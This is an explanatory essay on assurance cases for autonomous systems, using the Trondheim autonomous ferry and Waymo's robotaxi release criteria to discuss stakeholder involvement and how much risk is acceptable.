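# Assurance cases for autonomous systems: managing risk, sharing trust and creating value

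## What an assurance case is and what it is meant to achieve

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that people can depend on a system for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and chemical works write such cases, and regulators judge them. A case that covers only safety is usually called a safety case. Developers of autonomous systems, which decide and act with little or no direct human control, have adopted the method because they have few proven standards to follow.

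### Claim, argument and evidence

The common vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, a family of international standards for software and systems. ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current edition of the first part, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. An assurance case is an auditable document that supports a claim, within a given context, with a convincing and sound argument based on tangible evidence. The claim is what the developer asserts. The evidence is data from sources such as tests, inspections, simulations or audits. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, together with the assumptions it needs.

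Take a small ferry without a captain on a canal that other boats also use. A case for it, cut down to three lines and with invented figures, could read:

- Claim: during a crossing, the ferry stays at least ten metres from every other boat.
- Argument: the trials used the same ferry, canal and kinds of boat as the planned service, so distances in the trials are a good guide to distances in service.
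- Evidence: the logs of 400 trial crossings show no boat closer than ten metres.

The first line could be more specific. ISO's definition of a claim covers the property (here distance), its permitted values, the tolerable uncertainty, and the conditions and period for which the claim applies. A fuller version would give the strongest wind and worst visibility under which the claim applies, and the software release it covers.

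The second line sets an assurance case apart. Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that standards and guidelines generally specify only the evidence and leave the reasoning unstated. Once the developer has written the reasoning down, a reviewer can challenge it. For example, the reviewer can ask whether the trials included kayaks, which sit low in the water, and whether any trials took place after dark. If either was left out, 400 clean crossings support a narrower claim than the one on the first line.

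A real case has many layers of claims. The claim about distance would support a broader claim that the ferry is safe enough to carry passengers, and would depend on narrower claims about the cameras, the steering software and the thrusters. Engineers draw these structures in special notations and can divide them among suppliers through contracts that state what each component guarantees under listed assumptions.

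ISO's word "sound" is demanding, because in logic an argument is sound only if its premises are all true and its conclusion must follow. Rushby notes that the engineers who developed structured safety cases knew they could not reach proof, since nobody can test every path through even a moderately large program. Trial logs make a claim about future crossings more or less credible, and somebody has to judge whether it is credible enough. Following the standard does not settle that. The 2011 edition of the assurance-case part of ISO's *Systems and software engineering* set requirements for the structure of a case and the existence of its contents, but expressly none for their quality, so a company could have met it in full with a poor argument.

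### Piper Alpha and the spread of the practice

On 6 July 1988, an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, set off fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented its findings to Parliament on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Cullen had found communication failures and weak management control at the operator, Occidental. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, but the inspection system put too little emphasis on auditing how Occidental managed safety.

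The first of Cullen's 106 recommendations was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each of their installations, as Thompson and Taylor recall in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018). A new platform could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case, and most new rules would set goals instead of prescribing measures. The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

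Wilkinson (2002), writing in *Safety Cases* as an official in Australia's offshore safety administration, argues that the operator should write the case because the operator creates the risk and knows the plant better than any inspector can. In Wilkinson's view, the main benefit comes from preparing the case. While preparing theirs, the operators of one platform from the 1970s noticed long stretches of pressure relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves, and spent some £6 million on modifications. An accepted case also binds the operator, since it becomes an offence to run the installation in any other way. Wilkinson acknowledges, however, that some badly run installations submitted cases that made conditions look better than they were.

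Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change. Safety cases don't account for all of that fall, because in the same period the government also moved offshore safety to a new regulator, raised inspectors' pay to recruit more of them and required emergency shutdown valves. Detailed rules may also not have been the only problem before 1988. In the same Commons debate, the opposition's Frank Dobson said that the department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Detailed rules had worked well elsewhere when actively enforced. Wilkinson gives the example of British factories, where inspectors enforcing such rules greatly reduced accidents with power presses.

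Other industries had safety cases before the offshore industry did. British law had required them of nuclear plants since 1965, and chemical plants had come under a similar duty in 1984, after disasters at Flixborough in England and Seveso in Italy. After Piper Alpha, the practice spread to British railways and Australia's offshore industry. By 2015, Rushby writes, it was also used in defence, aviation, cars and medical devices, and the US Food and Drug Administration required a safety case from makers of infusion pumps. As users applied the same form of argument to security, environmental harm and general dependability, the broader term "assurance case" came into use.

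The explicit argument has a separate origin in software. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design in which computers handled the emergency shutdown. The safety case had until then been a narrative about the design, and the engineers working on it found no good way to fit computers into that narrative. They therefore required an argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals.

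### Why autonomy strains approval by standards

When systems are approved by standard, a committee studies past failures and writes down what prevents them, and each developer then shows that it has complied. This method has a strong record. Rushby cites British boiler explosions, which fell from 561 in the decade starting in 1866 to 317 in the decade starting in 1886, while deaths fell from 636 to 185 and working pressures rose. Airliner software has to meet up to 71 objectives in a guideline called DO-178C, and as of 2015 investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to software that failed to meet its requirements. But such a record applies only to systems that resemble the old ones.

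An autonomous ferry differs from them first in its surroundings. It shares the canal with swimmers, kayaks and vintage boats, and there is no end to the rare combinations it may meet. St. Clair, in *Autonomous urban mobility*, an article for the Norwegian assurance company DNV, calls this the long tail of possible scenarios. A ferry's operational design domain (the places, conditions and situations it is designed for) is simpler and more controlled than a car's, but it is still open, so trial sailings cannot cover every situation. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, doubt that trial experience alone can establish safety, especially when deliberate attacks are considered.

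Learned components cause a deeper problem because DO-178C assumes that engineers write requirements and then check the program against them. A vision system learns what a boat looks like from example images. Nobody has written a complete specification of a boat's appearance in rain, glare and dusk, so engineers have little to check the system against. Bloomfield and colleagues examined one attempt to get around this by proving that the system's answer stays the same when an image changes slightly. They found that researchers choose arbitrarily how large a change to allow. The proof also covers only the images they start from, and nobody can list every image a camera will record.

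A one-time approval suits a machine that stays as it was when inspected, but an autonomous system's software changes after approval. St. Clair expects autonomous vehicles to change throughout their lives and therefore to need continuous assurance. ISO's 2025 vocabulary for assurance cases leaves a gap here because it excludes the assurance of services in ongoing operation.

Finally, nobody on board can step in. The captain of an ordinary ferry handles many problems that designers and rule-writers failed to foresee, and people who write standards for the engine or the radar can rely on that. Without a captain, the software has to handle these problems, or an operator on shore has to do so over a communication link, and the developer has to argue that both can.

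An assurance case suits these conditions because the developer may choose the evidence, provided it justifies the choice. Standards still have a role, and Bloomfield and colleagues treat compliance as one source of evidence alongside testing, analysis and experience. The drawback is that a case written for a single system may have no readers outside the developer and the regulator, whereas many people review a committee's guideline. This was Rushby's largest worry, and he proposed building most cases from templates that the whole field had examined.

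### The ferry in Trondheim

The running example is milliAmpere 2, a small electric pilot ferry that belongs to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)* (Glomsrud and Bach, 2023) traces the idea to a professor there who opposed a footbridge that would have blocked the canal to vintage boats. Residents were also resisting new roads and bridges at the time. A research programme followed, and then a start-up, Zeabuz, to turn the idea into a service. DNV used the ferry as the reference case for TRUSST (Assuring Trustworthy, Safe and Sustainable Transport for All), a research project it led with Zeabuz, the company Marine Technologies and NTNU as partners. The Research Council of Norway partly funded the project, and the Norwegian Maritime Authority, the ferry company Torghatten and the municipality of Trondheim sat in a reference group.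 DNV wanted to find out how to build trust in this kind of system, for which it thought traditional assurance methods were poorly equipped. The chief executive of Zeabuz predicted that winning trust would be as hard as building the ferry and would take similar resources.

### DNV's three aims

TRUSST led to a broader proposal by DNV researchers Jon Arne Glomsrud, who managed the project, and Tita Alissa Bach. They argue that assurance lets society deploy a technology in such a way that "risk is managed, trust is shared, and value is created". The shorter conference version, Glomsrud and Bach (2025), also titled *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)*, has the same aim. They use "ecosystem of trust" to mean the people, technology, institutions and surroundings that depend on one another and need mutual trust before the technology can bring value. The people include passengers and regulators as well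 as engineers.

Cullen wanted operators to show that they had their hazards under control. Glomsrud and Bach also want the evidence to reach the public and help the ferry succeed. They suppose that evidence a developer gathers systematically and explains well justifies confidence in particular claims, such as the claim about keeping clear of other boats. In their account, justified confidence supports trust, which they define as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation of some benefit, and people who trust the ferry ride on it. The ferry can shorten commutes, reduce traffic or save the city from building a bridge only if people use it.

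"Assurance cases for autonomous systems" illustrates the chain with two imagined histories of a university's ferry project. In one, the university involves regulators and residents from the start, the ferry halves the commute from a peninsula to the city centre, and housing and offices spread to the far bank. In the other, a few engineers work alone and involve everyone else late. Hardly anyone rides the ferry, investors leave and the service closes.

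The stories illustrate the idea, but they are not data, and the second one fits the theory poorly. Some of its residents understand the benefits but keep driving out of habit, or work from home and don't need to cross, so more safety evidence would not have persuaded them to take the ferry. Trust can also grow through routine, without evidence, and Glomsrud and Bach consider this more dangerous than suspicion. In their example, an operator relies on the technology so much that he skips the boarding checklist. The ferry would then be full, and valuable for a while, even as its risk increased.

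Glomsrud and Bach concede that assurance "cannot guarantee trust", but they also call it "the only proven and available way" to foster trust of the right kind. They make this much larger claim without comparing assurance with any alternative, and they work for a company that sells it, so it is safer to treat the chain as a hypothesis.

Glomsrud and Bach's argument concerns a ferry with nobody in charge on board, but it could not yet be fully tested on the ferries, so they had to extrapolate. They wrote in 2023 that neither milliAmpere 2 nor a ferry of the same design in Stockholm was fully autonomous, and in 2025 that this was still the case. The plan in Stockholm was to start with a human operator on board and withdraw that person over time.

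## Finding out who is affected and what they need

Before anyone can argue that the Trondheim ferry is safe and worth having, they have to work out whom it could harm, how, and who should benefit. DNV's framework for what it calls digital assets, which are new, complex or intelligent systems that depend on digital technology, includes a procedure for this. DNV introduced the framework in *Assurance in the digital age* (2022), and Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues applied it to the ferry in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (2024). In Stage 1, the team profiles the system, its surroundings and the people with a stake in it. In Stage 2, the team gathers evidence that the system meets those people's needs.

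Glomsrud and colleagues found this groundwork missing from an earlier security case for autonomous vessels, which used an approach from the car industry. The case started from a set of goals but did not specify how they were defined.

### From description to requirements

The team begins by describing the system and its expected use in broad terms. Even a broad description of the ferry requires deciding what belongs to the system. St. Clair includes the docking and charging stations, the communication network, the remote support centre and a digital twin (a computer model that mirrors the real system). A team that described only the boat could overlook a failure of the network that connects it to the shore.

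Next, the team maps the context of use with a context diagram, a standard tool in systems engineering. The system sits in the middle, surrounded by the objects, people and conditions that affect it or that it affects, with lines showing how they are related. For the ferry, one line would run to kayakers, whom it has to avoid, and another to the operator on shore, who watches over it. The team also records the operational design domain, including the kinds of vessels and obstacles to expect in the canal.

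In the third step, the team analyses the needs and concerns of the stakeholders on the map, using two methods from business. "Jobs to be done" comes from the management scholar Clayton Christensen, who argued that people "hire" a product to get something done. A commuter, for instance, wants to reach work on time and dry, and doesn't particularly mind whether that involves a ferry. "Pains and gains" comes from Alexander Osterwalder's work on designing products that customers value. The team lists the pains, which are things that frighten or annoy people or cost them money as they try to get the job done, such as waiting on a wet quay because the ferry is full. It also lists the gains, which are things that would make the job go better, such as crossing without checking a timetable.

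Both methods were made for customers, but many of the ferry's stakeholders are not customers. A swimmer, for example, has no use for the ferry and mainly wants it to keep away. Glomsrud and colleagues therefore also look at each stakeholder's risks and what each needs in order to trust the ferry.

The fourth step is to turn this information into goals, losses, hazards and requirements. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders want to prevent, such as the death of a passenger. A hazard is a situation that could lead to a loss, such as the ferry sailing too close to another boat. A requirement is something the ferry must do to prevent a hazard. The approach comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. In DNV's version, the team checks each step of the operation against a list of sources of harm, which should help them find more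 hazards and write more specific requirements.

The team writes the requirements into a contract for the ferry. In the published example, the ferry must keep a minimum distance from any obstacle by adjusting its speed along a fixed path. The contract also lists assumptions about the path, the obstacles and the surroundings. The team normally goes through the four steps several times, because they may need to add someone to the map when they find a hazard late.

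This example covers only collision avoidance during the crossing, and engineers would surely have written that requirement without asking passengers. To be useful, the stakeholder analysis has to identify needs that are less obvious to engineers.

### Three groups of stakeholders

Glomsrud and Bach sort the ferry's stakeholders by how strongly an accident or near miss would affect them:

| Group | Who belongs to it | Whom they mainly have to trust | What they need | What they stand to lose |
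|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-hand | Passengers, remote operators, other boats, swimmers, kayakers | The other two groups | Safety, security, comfort, a better way to travel | Life, health, peace of mind, time |
| Second-hand | Developers, engineers, technicians, suppliers | The technology, each other, outside suppliers, the first-hand group | Passengers who use the ferry as intended; technology and suppliers that deliver what they should | Liability and public blame |
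| Third-hand | Investors, regulators, insurers, other funders | The second-hand group, each other and, to some extent, the first-hand group | Suitable regulations, accurate cost-benefit analysis, manufacturers and operators that comply | Reputation and money |

If the ferry changes how people travel, residents of the wider city join the first-hand group, and city governments, property developers and builders join the third-hand group. Glomsrud and Bach mostly take the passengers' point of view, because passengers bear the highest risk and can stop the ferry by refusing to use it.

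The table is a useful start, but it hides some relationships. Passengers and remote operators are in the same group, and the list of parties that group needs to trust leaves out its own members. But a passenger who falls ill depends on the operator, and a passenger travelling late at night has to trust the other people on board. Regulators share a group with investors, and Glomsrud and Bach describe the whole group as expecting the ferry to succeed, although a regulator has to be willing to turn it down.

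The three groups sort people by the harm they would suffer in an accident, so they also leave out the workers and wildlife that a ferry would harm even without one. St. Clair asks whether citizens worry about seafarers and shore workers losing their jobs, and counts wildlife among the interests to consider.

### What residents of Trondheim asked for

TRUSST, the research project behind the framework, set up a citizen panel to learn about such concerns. The consultancy Missions Publiques worked on the panel for DNV and Zeabuz from June 2021 to September 2022, helping to design the process and training local facilitators, according to its *Citizen panel on autonomous ferries (TRUSST)*. The plan was for 20 diverse residents. *A Mixed-Method Approach for Assessing User Perspectives in Autonomous Urban Ferries* (Pantelatos, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) also recommends a limit of 20 for practical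 reasons, and describes a setup with 15 participants and five facilitators. An outside company recruited the participants using a profile that covered postal code, use of transport, gender, age, disability, education and ethnicity.

The panel met for four sessions:

1. Participants heard presentations from Zeabuz, DNV and NTNU, and discussed safety, sustainability and the effects on society in small groups.
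2. Each participant took virtual crossings in a full-size model of the ferry: one in sunshine, one in snow, wind and thunder, and one in rain with other traffic.
3. They crossed the canal on milliAmpere 2 itself, with two safety operators on board. During the second part of the trial, a leisure boat crossed the ferry's path and made it stop.
4. After a talk by DNV on building an assurance case, they discussed what the developers should keep, reconsider or drop, and how the ferry could serve everyone.

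The researchers also gave out five questionnaires over the four sessions, repeating many of the questions to track changes in opinion. Pantelatos, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) report in *The Role of a Human Host Onboard of Urban Autonomous Passenger Ferries* that the panel came to see a human host on board as less important, though not steadily. In the last session, participants recommended hosts on the quays and a ferry that people can see into.

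Glomsrud and Bach summarise a related 2022 study in which Leander Pantelatos and Asun Lera St. Clair asked potential passengers about a ferry without crew. They don't say how many people took part. Participants were concerned about safety, and also about security, because nobody on board would have any authority. This led to discussions of surveillance cameras and a way to contact an operator on shore. Participants also wanted the ferry to work for children and disabled people, and suggested safety markings, braille, wheelchair access, childproof design, and announcements that passengers can both see and hear.

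A panel of this size is useful for discovering concerns but poor for measuring how common they are, and even for discovery, 15 people are few. If one resident in ten has a concern, a random group of 15 has about a 21% chance of including nobody who shares it. If one in a hundred has it, the chance is 86%. Deliberately recruiting disabled people was therefore sensible, because a random draw could easily have missed the people with the most to say about boarding.

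The recruiters also focused on residents who already used public transport. That makes it harder to learn what would persuade drivers, whom the ferry must attract to reduce traffic. Pantelatos and colleagues warn that participants may grow too positive over several meetings, especially when the hosts are helping to develop the ferry. All the listed speakers in the first session came from organisations in the project.

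A public trial of milliAmpere 2 in September and October 2022 provided a larger source of concerns. *Lessons learned from the trial operation of an autonomous urban passenger ferry* reports that the ferry carried more than 1,500 passengers. According to *User Experience of Autonomous Ferries*, researchers interviewed 164 people after their rides, and their findings included accessibility problems where the vessel meets the quay. Wheelchair access therefore depends on the design of both the ferry and the quay, which may have a different owner.

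### How one change affects several groups

Surveillance cameras show why the team can't deal with each concern separately. Cameras address the fear of crime, since an operator on shore can see an assault and send help, but they also record every other passenger, so the operating company has to comply with privacy law. The video becomes a target for hackers, so the developers have to protect it and their suppliers may have to change a component. Regulators and insurers will then want evidence that the protection works. Glomsrud and Bach call these consequences "ripple effects" and consider them the main reason to study stakeholders together.

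The panel's last questionnaire covered only part of this chain. Participants rated statements about having cameras on board and about their fear that someone might hack a ferry without a host, but none about privacy. Strong support for cameras would therefore not show that people had accepted the loss of privacy.

Thinking in terms of jobs to be done also helps here, because passengers want somebody to turn to, and cameras are only one way to provide that. Another is the panel's idea of hosts on the quays. *Robots as Hosts in Autonomous Buses* describes the same worry about passengers being alone together in small driverless buses, and reports an experiment in Stockholm in which passengers rode with either a robot host or a voice from the ceiling.

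### From a worry to a testable claim

Suppose a member of the panel says: "Nobody is on board if I fall ill." With invented figures, the team could work through Stage 1 as follows:

- Need: a passenger who falls ill gets help as quickly as on a ferry with a crew.
- Loss: a passenger dies or suffers lasting harm because help arrives late.
- Hazard: a passenger is ill on board, and nobody who could send help knows about it.
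- Requirement: passengers can call an operator on shore, who can direct the ferry to a quay and ask an ambulance to meet it.
- Claim: when a passenger presses the help button, an operator answers within 15 seconds in at least 99% of cases, at any hour of service and with up to four ferries per operator.

Anyone can test this claim by pressing the button at random times and measuring the delay. If operators answered 299 such calls in a row within 15 seconds, the team could be 95% confident that operators answer at least 99% of calls that quickly, provided the test calls were independent and resembled real ones.

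The difficulty is that the claim assumes the network is working and the operator is free. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) studied a sequence of emergencies, including a person overboard and a fire, in which the remote centre, rescue services and passengers had to coordinate. A test with one caller and a rested operator would provide little evidence of how the service would perform in those conditions. Answering the call is also only the first step in helping. On a 100-metre crossing, the ferry is always within about 50 metres of a quay, but the ferry company does not control the ambulance's arrival, so the contract has to list it as an assumption.

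Other passengers need different claims. Someone who has collapsed can't press a button, so the team may need a camera that detects a person lying on the floor, which would raise the privacy problem again. A deaf passenger can't use a voice link and would need a screen. The ferry could do very well on a single measure of response time and still fail both passengers.

### Making fairness a claim of its own

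The example starts from a concern somebody raised, whereas Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, start from ethical principles. They keep the structure of claims, arguments and evidence, but the top claim can be about fairness, explainability, accountability or sustainability. They consider safety too narrow a goal, since a power station can run safely and reliably while polluting its surroundings.

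Burr and Leslie give the example of an imagined hospital tool that uses machine learning to estimate which incoming patients are likely to get worse. The developers want to claim that it "helps advance health equity". Burr and Leslie consider this too vague, so they have the developers specify the tool, its users, its setting and what is meant by equity. The developers then look for properties of the tool and the project that would support the claim. For example, poorer patients may be missing from the data because they had less access to diagnosis. The team could ask clinicians and social workers to check for this, and cite their findings as evidence.

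Involving affected people in an assurance case can help justify the step from evidence to claim. Tests can show that a tool satisfies a particular mathematical definition of fairness, but not that this was the right definition to use. In Burr and Leslie's example, the developers argue that their definition is legitimate because a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose it after deliberation. If that deliberation never took place, the developers' argument doesn't support their choice of definition.

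For the ferry, the fairness claim might be that wheelchair users can board every departure without help, that they wait no longer than other passengers, or that the city offers them an equally fast alternative. Each version requires a different quay and budget. Engineers can measure whether each version is met, but they have no special authority to choose among them.

DNV's Stage 1 could arrive at the same claim, since *TRUstworthy, Safe and Sustainable Transport for all* describes a case that covers all the stakeholders' needs, but somebody would have to raise the need first. Burr and Leslie include fairness in the discussion even if everyone taking part can climb the steps. They also accept that the right decision may be to abandon a project. TRUSST's panel could recommend dropping parts of the ferry concept, but Missions Publiques describes its purpose as helping to "create the conditions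 of success".

One objection to ethical assurance is that companies could use it to make a bad project look good. Burr and Leslie reply that outsiders can find the gaps in a written argument and hold the company to account. That reply holds only if outsiders can read the argument. For evidence too sensitive to publish, they suggest independent auditors and versions with different levels of detail. They also concede that the method could overburden small organisations, and propose doing less of it for low-risk projects. Researchers at York and the Alan Turing Institute have since continued the work under the name "trustworthy assurance", with digital healthcare and mobile robots as test cases, according to the University of York's *Trustworthy Assurance for Autonomous Systems*.

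### Who decides who counts

Glomsrud and colleagues write that a team can extract a complete list of stakeholders from the context map. But the list can only be as complete as the map, which the developer's own team draws. If nobody thinks of the seafarers, no later step will reliably add them. The team also chooses whom to invite, who gives the presentations and which questions to ask.

In DNV's defence, any project has to start with somebody's list, and a written list is easier to challenge than an engineer's unstated assumptions. Because the steps repeat, participants can add people the team forgot. Glomsrud and Bach expect that tracing the links between stakeholders will reveal vulnerable groups in particular. The panel is weak evidence for this, since the team had already put disability in the recruitment profile and universal design on the agenda. A better safeguard would be to let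 somebody outside the project, such as the municipality, add names to the list and require the developer to justify in writing any it removes.

### When stakeholders want different things

Glomsrud and Bach want developers to address all stakeholders' concerns equally, which they call "epistemic justice". This principle helps developers hear everyone's concerns, but it doesn't settle conflicts between them. For example, a larger minimum distance between the ferry and other boats protects kayakers better but makes the ferry stop more often, so commuters wait longer. Glomsrud and colleagues published contracts in which whoever is responsible for the ferry guarantees that its settings include a safe minimum distance, but they don't explain how that party should choose the distance or whether kayakers have a say.

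Stage 1 shouldn't be expected to resolve this, since it is meant to find needs. But a conflict found before anyone builds the quay is much cheaper to settle than one found afterwards. The law settles some conflicts, for instance by setting a minimum standard of access. Others require a body with the authority to weigh benefit against risk. Burr and Leslie don't offer a ranking either. In their hospital example, fairness could rank above, below or alongside explainability, depending on the context.

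A citizens' assembly is a more ambitious form of deliberation, and Trondheim held one in 2025 on capturing carbon from a waste-to-energy plant. SINTEF's *Evaluate to what degree a "citizens assembly" could be a useful tool* found that such representative deliberation can strengthen legitimacy and produce useful recommendations where interests conflict. An assembly about the ferry could include drivers, boat owners and seafarers, and the city, rather than the developer, could run it.

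### What two invented ferries can show

The case for involving people early rests largely on two histories that Glomsrud and Bach imagined, in which a ferry succeeds after early involvement and fails after late involvement. A real ferry could fail even after everyone was consulted, because of high fares or a new bridge. It could also succeed without any consultation if the alternative is an hour in traffic.

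The stories are more useful as a planning exercise. In the one about success, people build homes and offices on the far bank, so a team that reads it will think of property developers and future residents, who wouldn't appear on a map of today's canal. Imagining failure can also help the team think of people who have no reason to cross.

DNV could test part of its theory on the next ferry with little effort. Before the first panel meeting, the engineers would write down every requirement they could think of and give the list to an outsider. Once the contract was final, the outsider would count the requirements in it that came from the panel and were not on the engineers' list. If there were hardly any, the engagement would have done little for the design, even if it had improved public goodwill. Finding out whether early involvement also makes a service more likely to survive would require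 comparing many real deployments.

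## Deciding how much risk is acceptable and for what benefit

Choosing the Trondheim ferry's minimum distance from kayakers requires an acceptance criterion, a rule for deciding when the remaining risk is low enough. Several such criteria are in use, and a system can pass one and fail another. Waymo (2025), the American driverless taxi company, says its industry has no consensus on how to establish that a vehicle is ready for deployment.

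### Four common criteria

British safety law expects operators to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator has to adopt every further precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The ferry's developer would list possible precautions, such as a second camera, a lower speed or an attendant on each quay, estimate what each would require and how much risk it would remove, and justify every one it rejected. The evidence is therefore mostly about these alternatives. A ferry with an excellent record could still fail if a cheap camera would make it safer. Because a more dangerous ferry could pass when no reasonably practicable precaution remains, regulators usually add an upper limit on risk.

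French rail engineers have long used a comparison instead, in which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one. This requires accident figures for the existing system and a credible prediction for the new one, both per trip or per passenger. The result depends heavily on which existing system is chosen. The ferry might compare well with driving round through city traffic but would almost certainly compare badly with a footbridge.

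For driverless cars, the usual comparison is with human drivers. Under a "positive risk balance", automated driving must cause less harm overall than human driving would have. To show this, the developer needs crash rates for both, matched for roads, weather and severity, and many miles of driving, because deaths are rare. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a German ethics commission proposed this test in 2017 together with other conditions, such as a ban on choosing crash victims by personal characteristics, though the industry usually mentions only the test.

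Car safety standards require "absence of unreasonable risk", a criterion that sets no fixed benchmark for comparison. ISO 26262, a standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". In practice, developers identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, and reduce each risk until they consider it acceptable. They need hazard analyses, tests of the protective measures, and reasons to think they have found nearly all the hazards. The definition does not specify whose moral concepts are valid or how much risk those concepts allow.

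A vehicle can have a good overall record and still pose an unreasonable risk. According to Koopman and Widen, the US road safety regulator has looked for patterns of dangerous behaviour and has not historically considered net harm. One recall concerned software that let vehicles roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

The top claim in Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides the risk by its source. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot left by the placement of sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car. Waymo sets acceptance criteria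 with measurable targets for each type.

For driving behaviour, the company checks its criteria against five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car started the conflict or responded to somebody else's action
- whether the criterion covers obeying rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the car was working normally or with a fault
- whether the criterion applies to single events or only to totals

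The grid helps engineers find gaps. For instance, a low average collision rate is little evidence of how the car drives with a failing sensor.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each new release. They fall roughly into four groups:

| Subject | Criteria | What Waymo looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Driving measured against a benchmark | Collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, impeded progress, rules of the road | Simulated conflicts compared with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver; predicted collisions per million miles compared with human rates; rates of improper stops and strandings; compliance with traffic rules |
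| Harms that an average could hide | Vulnerable road users, high-severity assessment | Encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists; situations with a high potential for injury |
| Engineering work | System safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation, conservative severity estimates, risk management | Completion of hazard analyses and tests; the worst plausible result of each software bug; deadlines for resolving any risk above "very low" |
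| Problems in service | Field safety | Continuous monitoring, with the option of suspending the service |

The specialist responsible for each method reports on the release, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation starts, which makes them harder to relax after the results are known.

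The board decides how Waymo deploys the release as well as whether to deploy it. It can exclude driving in dense fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage or allocate more of the miles to cities the company knows better. A mileage cap limits how many people could be hurt if a prediction is wrong, though it doesn't make any single trip safer.

No criterion outranks the others, and one indicator seldom blocks a release, although single events have blocked deployments in the past. Favarò and colleagues think it is impossible at present to combine all the risks into one number, so the people involved weigh them qualitatively. That is reasonable for risks as different as a hacked car and a clipped kerb, but it is hard to check. The 2025 paper also leaves out the targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore see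 which criteria Waymo uses but not what results it would accept. All three levels of approval are also inside the company, even though the definition of unreasonable risk refers to society's moral concepts.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

In Britain, Parliament has set part of the standard itself. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without them. The first version takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it.

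The draft that the Department for Transport (2026) published for consultation in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles*, sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers and no higher. This is still stricter than a comparison with the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

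The draft contains ten principles, most of which describe good driving, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Others require vehicles to interact safely with the emergency services and to stay within their design limits. Under the sixth, which covers the distribution of risk, vehicles should improve road safety "for all" and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

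The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and left it out. For some time, British deployments will be too small to show statistically whether a fleet has met such a target, and collision figures are available only after the decision to authorise. Assessors would instead look at how the vehicle behaves in simulation, on test tracks and on the road, much as an examiner assesses a driver in a driving test.

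The department then assumes, in the weakest step of its argument, that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. A driving test can be short because examiners can assume a great deal about any human candidate, including that they will recognise a person in unusual clothes. Koopman and Widen give the example of a vision system whose training data contained too few people dressed in yellow. It might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person, but could still pass a test on a street without roadworks.

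The industry association ITS UK supports the principles. However, in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), it asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements to go with them. The word "disproportionate" in the sixth principle shows why, since a developer and a cyclists' group could interpret it very differently.

### Risk shifted onto other people

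When a driverless taxi can't work out what to do, it often stops where it is. This protects its passengers and the people nearby, but if the taxi blocks a fire engine, it puts the people waiting for help at risk. In 2023, emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later rose to 74.

Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents injured anyone, so they would hardly appear in a comparison of crash rates. A conventional hazard analysis could count the stop as a success, because the car stops to avoid collisions. Koopman and Widen use the case to argue that safety should mean satisfying a set of constraints, only one of which is reducing total harm. Others can limit the risk to a particular group, forbid a pattern of harm or require the system to obey the law. They consider a system acceptably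 safe only if a safety case shows that it meets every constraint.

They think a car company can't realistically analyse every effect its vehicles might have on a city, so they propose simple rules of behaviour. For example, a robotaxi would leave the traffic lane when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if the software detects no risk of collision. It would also avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. Waymo's criterion on impeded progress partly addresses the same problem by setting target rates for strandings and for delays to other vehicles. But a low average rate is a weaker protection than a rule, because a single stop in the wrong place can matter more than many harmless ones.

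Koopman and Widen also worry about where the incidents happen. Eleven of the 74 took place around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. They note that it is also one of the country's busiest areas for emergency calls, so the figure is not evidence that robotaxis behave worse there. But people who already have more emergencies bear more of the risk.

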